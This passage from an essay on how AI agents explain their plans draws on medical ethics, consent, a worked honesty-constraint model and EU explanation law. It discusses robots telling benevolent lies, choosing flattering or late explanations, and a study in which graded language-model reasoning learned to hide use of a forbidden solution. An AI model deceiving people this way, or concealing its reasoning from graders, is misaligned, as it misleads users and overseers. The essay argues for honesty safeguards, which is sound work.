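
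Chakraborti and Kambhampati accept much of this objection. They think deception is hard to justify over repeated interactions unless designers can quantify trust, and they ask for evidence of real long-term gains. They also borrow the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea of "cumulative harm". A doctor who prescribes a placebo knows it has no clinical effect and relies on the patient's trust, which is likely to erode as the practice becomes common knowledge. They cite three conditions for using placebos: the illness often responds to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription. A lie about the door would fail the second condition, because the honest explanation is safe and only one correction longer.

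How much harm discovery does depends on how the explanation departs from validity. When Dave noticed the collapsed wall, the robot only had to add that the area was blocked. If he had noticed a door that the robot had denied, he would have had reason to doubt the rest of his map. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* argues that the difference is often smaller in medicine. It compares two patients who end up with the same false belief whether or not anyone gave them misleading information, and suggests that withholding information can arguably be as damaging as lying. It also cites Jackson and Benn, who think lying does more harm to trust in the community. The pool example fits their view better, because only the denial adds an error to Dave's map.

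### Doctors who kept the truth from patients

An agent that knows more than the person might claim the right to decide how much to tell them, as doctors did for centuries. The Hippocratic *Decorum*, an ancient text of advice for doctors that Chakraborti and Kambhampati quote, recommends "concealing most things from the patient", on the ground that many patients had got worse after hearing what lay ahead. But the *Precepts*, in *Hippocrates Collected Works I*, observe that some patients recover even though they know they are in danger, and another Hippocratic text advises doctors to win patients' confidence by telling them what will happen.

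In 1871 the American doctor Oliver Wendell Holmes told graduating medical students that a patient had no more right to the whole truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag. He said the patient should get "just so much as is good for him". *A half century of electronic fetal monitoring and bioethics* describes this as advice to conceal almost everything, and places it in a long tradition of doctors deciding what is best.

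Holmes had been more guarded in his *Valedictory Address* of 1858. There he called a lie a deadly poison that, like arsenic, a doctor may sometimes give for the patient's welfare but never for selfish reasons. His rule was "plain speaking, with plenty of discreet silence".

He told two stories. In one, a sledge crushed an old doctor to death while one of his patients was critically ill. She asked the minister whether the doctor was badly hurt, and he said yes. She asked whether the doctor was suffering much, and the minister truthfully said no. She went to sleep without knowing that her doctor was dead, and learned the whole story when it was safer. The minister's statements were true, but he chose them for their effect on the listener, as can happen with a preferred explanation. However, he had a pressing reason, and someone told her the truth later. An agent that chooses explanations only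 to please has no such reason, and may never return to what it left out.

In the other story, a young man asked Holmes to examine his chest and then asked whether he had tubercles, a sign of tuberculosis. Holmes said yes. The man died within six weeks, and Holmes never doubted that the news had hastened his death. But Holmes had found the disease far advanced, so the man might have died just as soon if Holmes had said nothing. A doctor who believes that the truth kills will see every such death as further proof. A designer who never compares an agent's lies with honest explanations could make the same mistake.

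*The Medical Conscience* (1906) makes a better case for careful disclosure. Patients often lack technical knowledge, so a doctor who tries to describe their condition exactly may leave them thinking they are much sicker than they are. Similarly, in Fetch, a true fact about crouching can make a good plan look impossible. This is a reason to choose facts that leave the person with an accurate picture, whether or not those facts are comforting. The article also defends softening a fatal diagnosis, partly because the diagnosis may be wrong. But that could equally be a reason to tell the patient, who could then ask for another opinion.

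Modern medical ethics generally rejects benevolent deception. *An “ethics of strangers”?* links this to respect for patients' autonomy, but notes that some philosophers, including Gerald Dworkin, still defend a few lies, such as those that postpone the truth until the patient is readier to hear it or spare them a harsh truth that could make no positive difference. But a doctor who doesn't know the patient can only make an educated guess about which truths fit these descriptions. A robot that has only an estimate of Dave's beliefs and a set of weights learned from other people is in much the same position.

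Knowing the facts better also doesn't mean knowing what the person values. *The doctor's dilemma* (Swaminath, 2008) recounts a short story by Narayan about a doctor whose critically ill friend wants to write a will if he is unlikely to survive. The doctor misleads him to keep his hopes up, and the friend survives. If he had died, he would have left no will, and the doctor could not have known from his training how much that mattered to his friend. Similarly, the pool robot may know exactly where the rubble is without knowing why Dave wants the photo.

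Chakraborti and Kambhampati admit that their own position on deceptive robots is similarly patronising. They also point out that doctors and patients accept an unequal relationship for a time because they expect treatment to restore the patient's independence, whereas a person's relationship with a machine generally has no such goal.

### What the law expects doctors to tell

Chakraborti and Kambhampati write that when deception led to failed treatment, the verdict almost always went against the doctor because the patient hadn't properly consented. But the two cases they cite concern missing consent and a missing warning, not lies.

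In *Slater v Baker and Stapleton* (1767), a man with a healing leg fracture hired a surgeon and an apothecary to remove the bandage. They broke the bone again without his consent and fitted a toothed steel device to straighten it. The English court upheld an award of £500. It noted that surgeons regarded consent as necessary and that a patient needs to know what is coming so that he can prepare himself.

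In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon operated on a woman's back without warning her of a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage. He operated competently, but the damage occurred. The woman claimed that, if warned, she would have sought further advice first, not that she would never have had the operation. The House of Lords ruled in her favour by three votes to two, because the duty to warn would otherwise have given her no protection. The ruling counts against an agent that excuses an omission by saying the person would probably have agreed, because the person may have wanted to think about it first.

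English courts have sometimes sided with the doctor, even when the doctor lied. In *Hatcher v Black* (1954), a doctor who knew that an operation carried a slight risk to a woman's voice told her there was no risk, and the operation damaged her voice. The judge told the jury that the law did not condemn a doctor who did this to spare a patient worry, and she lost the case. In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords rejected the claim of a patient whose surgeon had not warned her of a small risk to her spinal cord, and left how much a doctor must disclose largely to medical opinion.

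*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) changed this. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because she thought the danger to the baby was very small and that women told about the risk would choose a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

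In Montgomery, the patient's concerns add to what the doctor has to say. An agent that minimises total weight uses the person's preferences only to decide which facts to mention or omit. Under a rule like Montgomery's, the robot would have to mention the new wall if it knew, or should have known, that Tom planned to use the north route tomorrow. His dislike of bad news would not excuse leaving the wall out. The court allowed doctors to withhold information that would seriously harm a patient's health, but not to use this exception to prevent a choice they think unwise.

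The comparison is limited because these cases concern treatment, which a doctor may not normally give without the patient's agreement, whereas people often ask a robot to explain something it has already done. It fits best when the person can still stop the agent, as Dave can, because the robot sends him its plan before setting off.

### Agreeing in advance to less valid explanations

If agents are going to deceive people for the greater good, Chakraborti and Kambhampati want them to establish consent at the outset. They are unsure, though, whether people can consent to being deceived.

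Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives a reason to doubt this. Kant argued that someone who makes a false promise treats the other person in a way that person could not possibly agree to. The same applies to a lie about the door, because if Dave knew enough to agree to the lie as the robot told it, he would no longer believe it.

One reply is that people can agree to a practice without knowing about each instance. Volunteers in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo and that nobody will tell them which pill they have. But they agree only to stay ignorant, since the researchers don't tell them that the pill is the real drug. People knowingly ask for simplified accounts, and a patient can tell a doctor they would rather not hear about the risks. In all these cases, the person knows there is more to learn. The right test of consent is therefore whether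 an explanation still works once the person knows what kind it is.

| Departure | What the agent would have to disclose | Whether the explanation still works |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving false beliefs in place | that it gives only enough facts to justify its decision | yes, and the person knows not to rely on the rest of their map |
| Giving up stability | that further facts may undo the explanation | yes, for the time being |
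| Giving a true reason it did not use | that its reasons may not be the ones it followed | as a justification, but not as a guide to what the agent will do next |
| Denial or invention | that it sometimes says things it knows are false | usually not |

Suppose Dave is 95% sure from the blueprint that the door exists. He has agreed that the robot may deny one in ten existing doors to save time, and he knows it always tells him when a door really is gone. If the robot says there is no door, he should still think the door is about 66% likely to be there, because 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.05) ≈ 0.66. So if Dave remembers the agreement, the lie doesn't explain the robot's route to him.

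If Dave decides to treat any such claim as shorthand for "trust me, this route is best", the robot could tell him that instead, which is just as short and is true. The lie adds something only if he forgets the agreement, and then the agreement does little to justify the lie. He also can't easily withdraw his consent if he never knows when the robot is relying on it.

When asked, people draw roughly the same distinction. In *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, 41.5% of respondents thought that, in the abstract, false information is worse than misleading true information, 16% thought the reverse, and 42.5% thought the two equivalent. In specific medical cases, however, many accepted partial disclosure and very few accepted outright lies.

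Consent to short explanations is also limited. *Robot Betrayal* distinguishes deception about the outside world from deception about a robot's own hidden states, and treats the second as a form of betrayal. If Dave asks for brief explanations of the building, he hasn't agreed that the robot may hide how it chooses them. He might welcome an agent that picks the shortest explanation but object to one that picks the most flattering. If he consented to "simplified explanations" in a long user agreement, he still wouldn't know which he was getting. A loan applicant may have to accept the lender's terms to apply at all, so it is also doubtful how voluntary their consent would be.

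### People who did not agree

Dave can consent only for himself. If he has asked for short explanations, he knows that the robot may have left parts of his map uncorrected. A medic who borrows the map doesn't know this, so an omission that Dave accepted can mislead the medic. A denial is worse, because it removes a door from the map that the medic might need. In Narayan's story, the friend's family presumably had the most to lose if he had died without a will, and the doctor never consulted them.

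Loan applicants have a similar problem. The rejected woman who never learned that the program would have accepted her as a man was happy with her explanation, and she might even have asked not to hear about anything she couldn't change. But other women could have used the fact she missed as evidence to challenge the program, and she can give up only her own interest in knowing it.

Third parties can also strengthen the case for deception. The victims trapped in the building never consented either, and they would probably accept a lie to Dave if it brought help sooner. This supports lying only if the lie saves time that no honest explanation could. An agent could protect later readers by recording every difference between its model and Dave's and noting which ones it told him. That would help an auditor who knows to ask for the record, but not a medic who is already following Dave's map.

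## Using preferences within a limit on validity

A designer can let an agent use people's preferences and still limit how much validity it gives up. One way is to make validity a constraint, so that the agent compares weights only among true and complete explanations. Another is to allow false statements but penalize the agent for each one.

Let W(E) be the total weight of an explanation E, and F(E) the number of false statements in it. Both designs consider only complete explanations. The constraint design minimises

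W(E), subject to F(E) = 0,

and the price design minimises

W(E) + λ × F(E),

where λ is the penalty for each false statement. The 2017 method of Chakraborti and colleagues uses a constraint, because every edit has to agree with the agent's model whatever costs the designer attaches to the edits.

On the map with three shorter routes and the locked door, the preferred true explanation is {n1, m2, s1}, with a total weight of 4. Suppose the robot could instead falsely claim that a gate where the three routes meet is shut, which takes one line and has a weight of 1. If the design only adds a penalty of λ for a false explanation, the total for this claim is 1 + λ, so the robot chooses it over the true explanation whenever λ is below 3.

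That threshold changes with the map and the person. The table keeps the weight of the false claim at 1.

| Situation | Weight of the preferred true explanation | The robot lies if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| The three-route map | 4 | 3 |
| The same map, but the robot must mention the new wall (n2) | 6 | 5 |
| Ten shorter routes, each with its own blockage of weight 1 | 10 | 9 |
| The three-route map, for someone who hates hearing about the south blockage (s1 weighs 50) | 52 | 51 |

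With λ set to 4, the robot is honest in the first situation and lies in the other three. A fixed penalty therefore fails to prevent lying when the true explanation is long, which is also when the person will find it hardest to check what they hear. It fails most easily for someone who dislikes a fact they need. Under the constraint, the weight of s1 doesn't affect what the robot says, because every true and complete explanation includes s1.

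Another drawback of counting false statements is that one sweeping lie about a gate is penalised less than two small ones about wet floors, even though it distorts the map more. A designer could score each falsehood by the harm it might do, but then the robot has to predict that harm.

A high enough penalty λ on false statements works like a constraint. The seven blockages weigh 18 in total, and listing them all is always a complete explanation, so the robot never lies on this map if λ is at least 18. But forbidding false statements is simpler, because the designer would otherwise have to recalculate this threshold for every map and every person, and again whenever the agent learned new weights on a different scale.

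### When every true explanation is too long

The agent can always satisfy the constraint by listing every difference, but a limit on length may leave it with no valid explanation. If the radio link can carry only one fact, the robot can't give a complete and true explanation of its detour, because the shortest one has two facts, though it could still cite the gate if it were allowed to lie.

An honest robot can give an incomplete explanation instead of a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues' broadest definition of an explanation requires only that the corrections bring the agent's plan closer to the best plan in the person's model. Suppose the robot's route is 100 metres long and the person's map shows shorter routes of 70 metres (north), 80 metres (middle) and 90 metres (south). The robot's route then looks 30 metres too long. Mentioning the locked door rules out the north and middle routes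 and cuts the excess to 10 metres. Mentioning n1 cuts it to 20, and mentioning s1 leaves it at 30. The door is therefore the best single fact to mention, as long as the robot adds that it has not yet explained why it avoided the south route.

Sometimes the person has only one alternative in mind. If they ask "why not the north route?", mentioning the wet floor answers the question, and that explanation weighs no more than the lie.

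The constraint's drawback is whatever goes wrong while the explanation is incomplete. The person may order the robot onto a blocked route, or spend a minute waiting for the second fact. In a rescue this could matter, and someone who would rather penalise false explanations than forbid them will say that no rule about truth is worth a life. That is a fair objection to a constraint with no exceptions, but a weaker argument for a penalty, because a penalty permits a lie whenever the benefit outweighs it, even if the only benefit is sparing someone a fact they dislike. People could instead decide in advance which emergencies lift the constraint.

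The constraint also protects people only if the program actually checks it. To save time, Chakraborti and colleagues tried replacing the full test of completeness with quicker ones, such as whether the plan can be carried out and whether each action contributes something. On two logistics problems, the quicker version stopped at three facts, which were true but can't have been a complete explanation because the shortest complete one had five.

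Some parts of validity, such as stability, can be weighed against a preference for brevity. For Fetch, the shortest explanation has one fact and the shortest stable one has two. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the person will later learn about the crouch, and that sorting out the confusion would take as much effort as five extra facts. The expected effort is then equal to 1.5 facts, which is more than the one extra fact needed for stability, so the robot should give the second fact immediately. If the chance is only 10%, it can reasonably wait. A wrong choice wastes some of the person's time, but the robot has not told them anything false.

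### Finding where the choice is free

The constraint leaves some facts open to preference and fixes others. Without the locked door, the three-route map has six minimal explanations, and s1 is in all of them, so the robot has to mention it, however unwelcome it is. The robot can use preferences to choose between the two blockages on the north route and among the three on the middle route.

A program can find the fixed facts without listing every minimal explanation:

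1. It finds one minimal explanation, say {n1, m1, s1}. Any fact outside this set is not in every minimal explanation.
2. For each fact in the set, it searches for another complete explanation of the same length that does without that fact.
3. If the search fails, the fact is in every minimal explanation and the agent must tell it.

Here the search can replace n1 with n2, and m1 with m2 or m3, but it finds no substitute for s1. The program needs at most one extra search for each fact in the explanation.

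If the door is locked, {d, s1} is the only minimal explanation, so both facts pass this test. But the robot could leave out the door by giving a longer explanation, which the person in the weighted example would prefer. An agent that ranks explanations by weight should so look for facts that appear in every complete explanation, whatever its length. On a map, the robot can easily find these facts by starting with all seven blockages, leaving out one at a time and checking whether a shorter route reopens. This happens only when it leaves out s1.

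The shortcut gives a different result for Fetch. The full list is incomplete without the fact that tucking also makes the robot crouch, but the single correction about the tucked arm is complete without it. In general, the shortcut finds the facts common to all monotonic explanations. A monotonic explanation has to stay complete when the person learns everything else, so it must include any fact whose removal makes the full list incomplete. Conversely, if the full list is complete without a fact, the list minus that fact is itself a monotonic explanation. With ten differences, the shortcut takes ten checks instead of a search through 1,024 selections.

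Facts that explain today's route equally well may not be equally useful to the person. If the robot knows that Tom will use the north route tomorrow, the designer can add n2, the new wall, to the facts the robot must tell him and use preferences to choose the rest. The best explanation is then {n2, m2, s1}, with a weight of 6 instead of 4.

### Safeguards and their limits

An agent that stays within the limit on validity can still choose facts that please people but leave them badly informed. Several safeguards reduce this risk, but none eliminates it.

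When a person will work with the agent again, the agent can prefer monotonic explanations, but these are stable only for one plan and one version of the agent's model. Even a monotonic explanation can fail if someone clears the rubble or the robot finds that it mistook a shadow for an obstacle. It can also leave many of the person's false beliefs uncorrected.

An agent can make a long explanation easier to take in by giving it in instalments during the task, which weakens the case for shortening it. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) developed three ways to do this. The first explains all of the plan so far in each instalment, and looks for facts that later instalments can't undermine. The second explains only the next action, assuming that a busy person won't look back. The third allows for the person having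 several equally good plans in mind, and explains only when the robot's actions fit none of them.

The researchers tested these methods on people supervising a simulated Mars rover. The supervisors did not know that the rover had limited storage or that its camera needed calibrating. They had to flag questionable actions while solving spatial puzzles. Of the 30 actions, 2 really were random insertions. The researchers recruited 150 people and kept 94 valid responses, about 19 for each method.

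| How people received the explanation | Share of actions judged correctly | Actions flagged (2 were wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal explanation, all at once | 0.80 | 7.3 |
| Minimal explanation, split at random | 0.75 | 8.8 |
| Instalments that explain the plan so far | 0.86 | 5.3 |
| Instalments that explain the next action | 0.85 | 5.3 |
| Instalments that fit any of the person's best plans | 0.87 | 4.9 |

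People also reported a lower workload with the three planned methods. Splitting the facts at random made judgements worse than giving them all at once, so the benefit came from the timing.

Nearly all of the gain came from people flagging fewer sound actions. If the accuracy figures are averages over all 30 actions, they imply that people given planned instalments missed, on average, about 0.5 of the two bad actions, against 0.3 for people who heard everything at once. With so few participants, that difference could easily be chance, but the study can't rule out that some of the improvement came from people accepting whatever the rover did. The researchers themselves interpreted the lower number of flagged actions as a sign of trust.

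Explanations given in instalments can also contain more facts. On five simulated rover problems, explaining each next action took seven or eight facts in total, while the minimal explanation had three to six. Someone who can absorb the extra facts ends up with fewer false beliefs.

The weakness is that the person may learn a fact too late to use it. In Zakershahrak and colleagues' example, a voice assistant guides a man named Mark through a busy morning and doesn't tell him that his car has broken down until it is time to call a taxi. Mark might have wanted to know before breakfast, so he could ask a colleague for a lift. An agent that follows preferences could put off mentioning unwelcome facts until nobody can act on them. If the person has to approve the plan in advance, as Dave does, the agent should first give them every fact relevant to that decision.

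An easier safeguard is for the agent to say that its account is a selection and offer the rest. This cancels the implicature that misled Tom, but it does little for people who never ask, and people soon stop noticing a fixed disclaimer on every explanation. Saying what kind of thing is missing would help more. After giving {n1, m2, s1}, the robot could add that it knows of four more obstacles and that one of them is a new wall on the north route, although this would already tell Tom the missing fact.

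The agent can also show two explanations that differ as much as possible. If Ruth hears both {n1, m2, s1} and {n2, m1, s1}, she can see that the burst pipe was not the only thing closing the north route. Together, the sets cover five of the seven blockages. This safeguard fails if the provider can choose any pair it likes. For example, a lender could show a rejected woman two counterfactuals that both leave out her sex. A fixed rule, such as always adding the explanation that shares the fewest facts with the preferred one, makes it harder to hide a fact this way. But with thousands of candidates, even a pair chosen honestly can leave out the explanation that matters.

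Designers can check all of this by testing what people can predict instead of asking whether they are satisfied. After the explanation, the robot might ask Tom which way it will go once the floor is dry. If he answers "the north route", he hasn't learned about the wall. Such questions can also expose an unfaithful reason, because a robot that follows a preset route won't always do what its stated reason leads Dave to predict. The driving study described earlier came close to such a test, because it counted mistakes as well as preferences.

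Prediction tests detect only errors that affect the answers to the questions asked. If Dave believes the lie that there is no door, he will still correctly predict that the robot won't use it. The test won't expose the lie until someone asks what happens after the rubble is gone. An agent trained to do well on a fixed set of questions may also learn to mention only the facts that help with those questions.

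Developers of language models can hide a model's stated reasoning from the programs that grade its responses. If a grader scores the reasoning, training favours reasoning that looks good, which in Ferreira and colleagues' maths task meant not admitting to having used the forbidden solution. Hiding the reasoning removes this direct pressure but doesn't make the reasoning faithful. It also doesn't protect an explanation in the final answer, which the grader still has to read. Training that changes how the model writes answers may also change how it writes its reasoning.

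### What European law requires of an explanation

These safeguards are mostly voluntary. For some decisions about people, however, EU law sets requirements for what an explanation contains.

The main judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

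The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court ruled that this means explaining the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation has to let the person understand which of their data the program used. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it sent the customer, the agency has to explain the difference.

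The words "actually applied" require faithfulness more directly than anything in model reconciliation does. An agency can't justify a refusal with a true reason that played no part in it. The ruling also requires the explanation to be true, at least about how the agency made the assessment. It doesn't require completeness in the planning sense, since the agency doesn't have to show that every alternative decision would have been worse. But the explanation must include whatever the person needs to contest the decision. The court did not discuss whether an explanation should still hold once more facts are known.

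The ruling allows providers to tailor explanations, and to some extent requires it, because they have to select what to include to be concise. The court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the ruling doesn't specify which counterfactual to give when there are several. A lender could still prefer the one about income, but if the program had used the applicant's sex, the lender would also have to make that clear.

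A provider can't withhold the explanation just by calling it a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The provider, which has the most to gain from selecting a flattering explanation, therefore doesn't make that decision.

The GDPR right covers decisions that a program makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that people make with a program's help. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, affected people have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken". The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but only if other EU law doesn't already grant it and the person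 believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

It is unclear when people can start to rely on Article 86. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable, partly because technical standards were late. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), most of the Act still applies from August 2026, but the requirements for Annex III systems have moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes the delay as covering Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it still seems to apply from 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the delayed part, so the right may have little practical effect until December 2027.

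"Main elements" also gives providers more freedom than "actually applied", since somebody has to decide which elements are the main ones. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants to narrow that freedom. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the GDPR's definition of the right carries over to the AI Act, and asks the EU for guidelines on what makes an explanation meaningful. If courts accept the argument, a bank employee who rejects a loan on a program's advice will have to explain how the program actually reached that advice. The employee could still choose examples that the applicant finds easy to follow.
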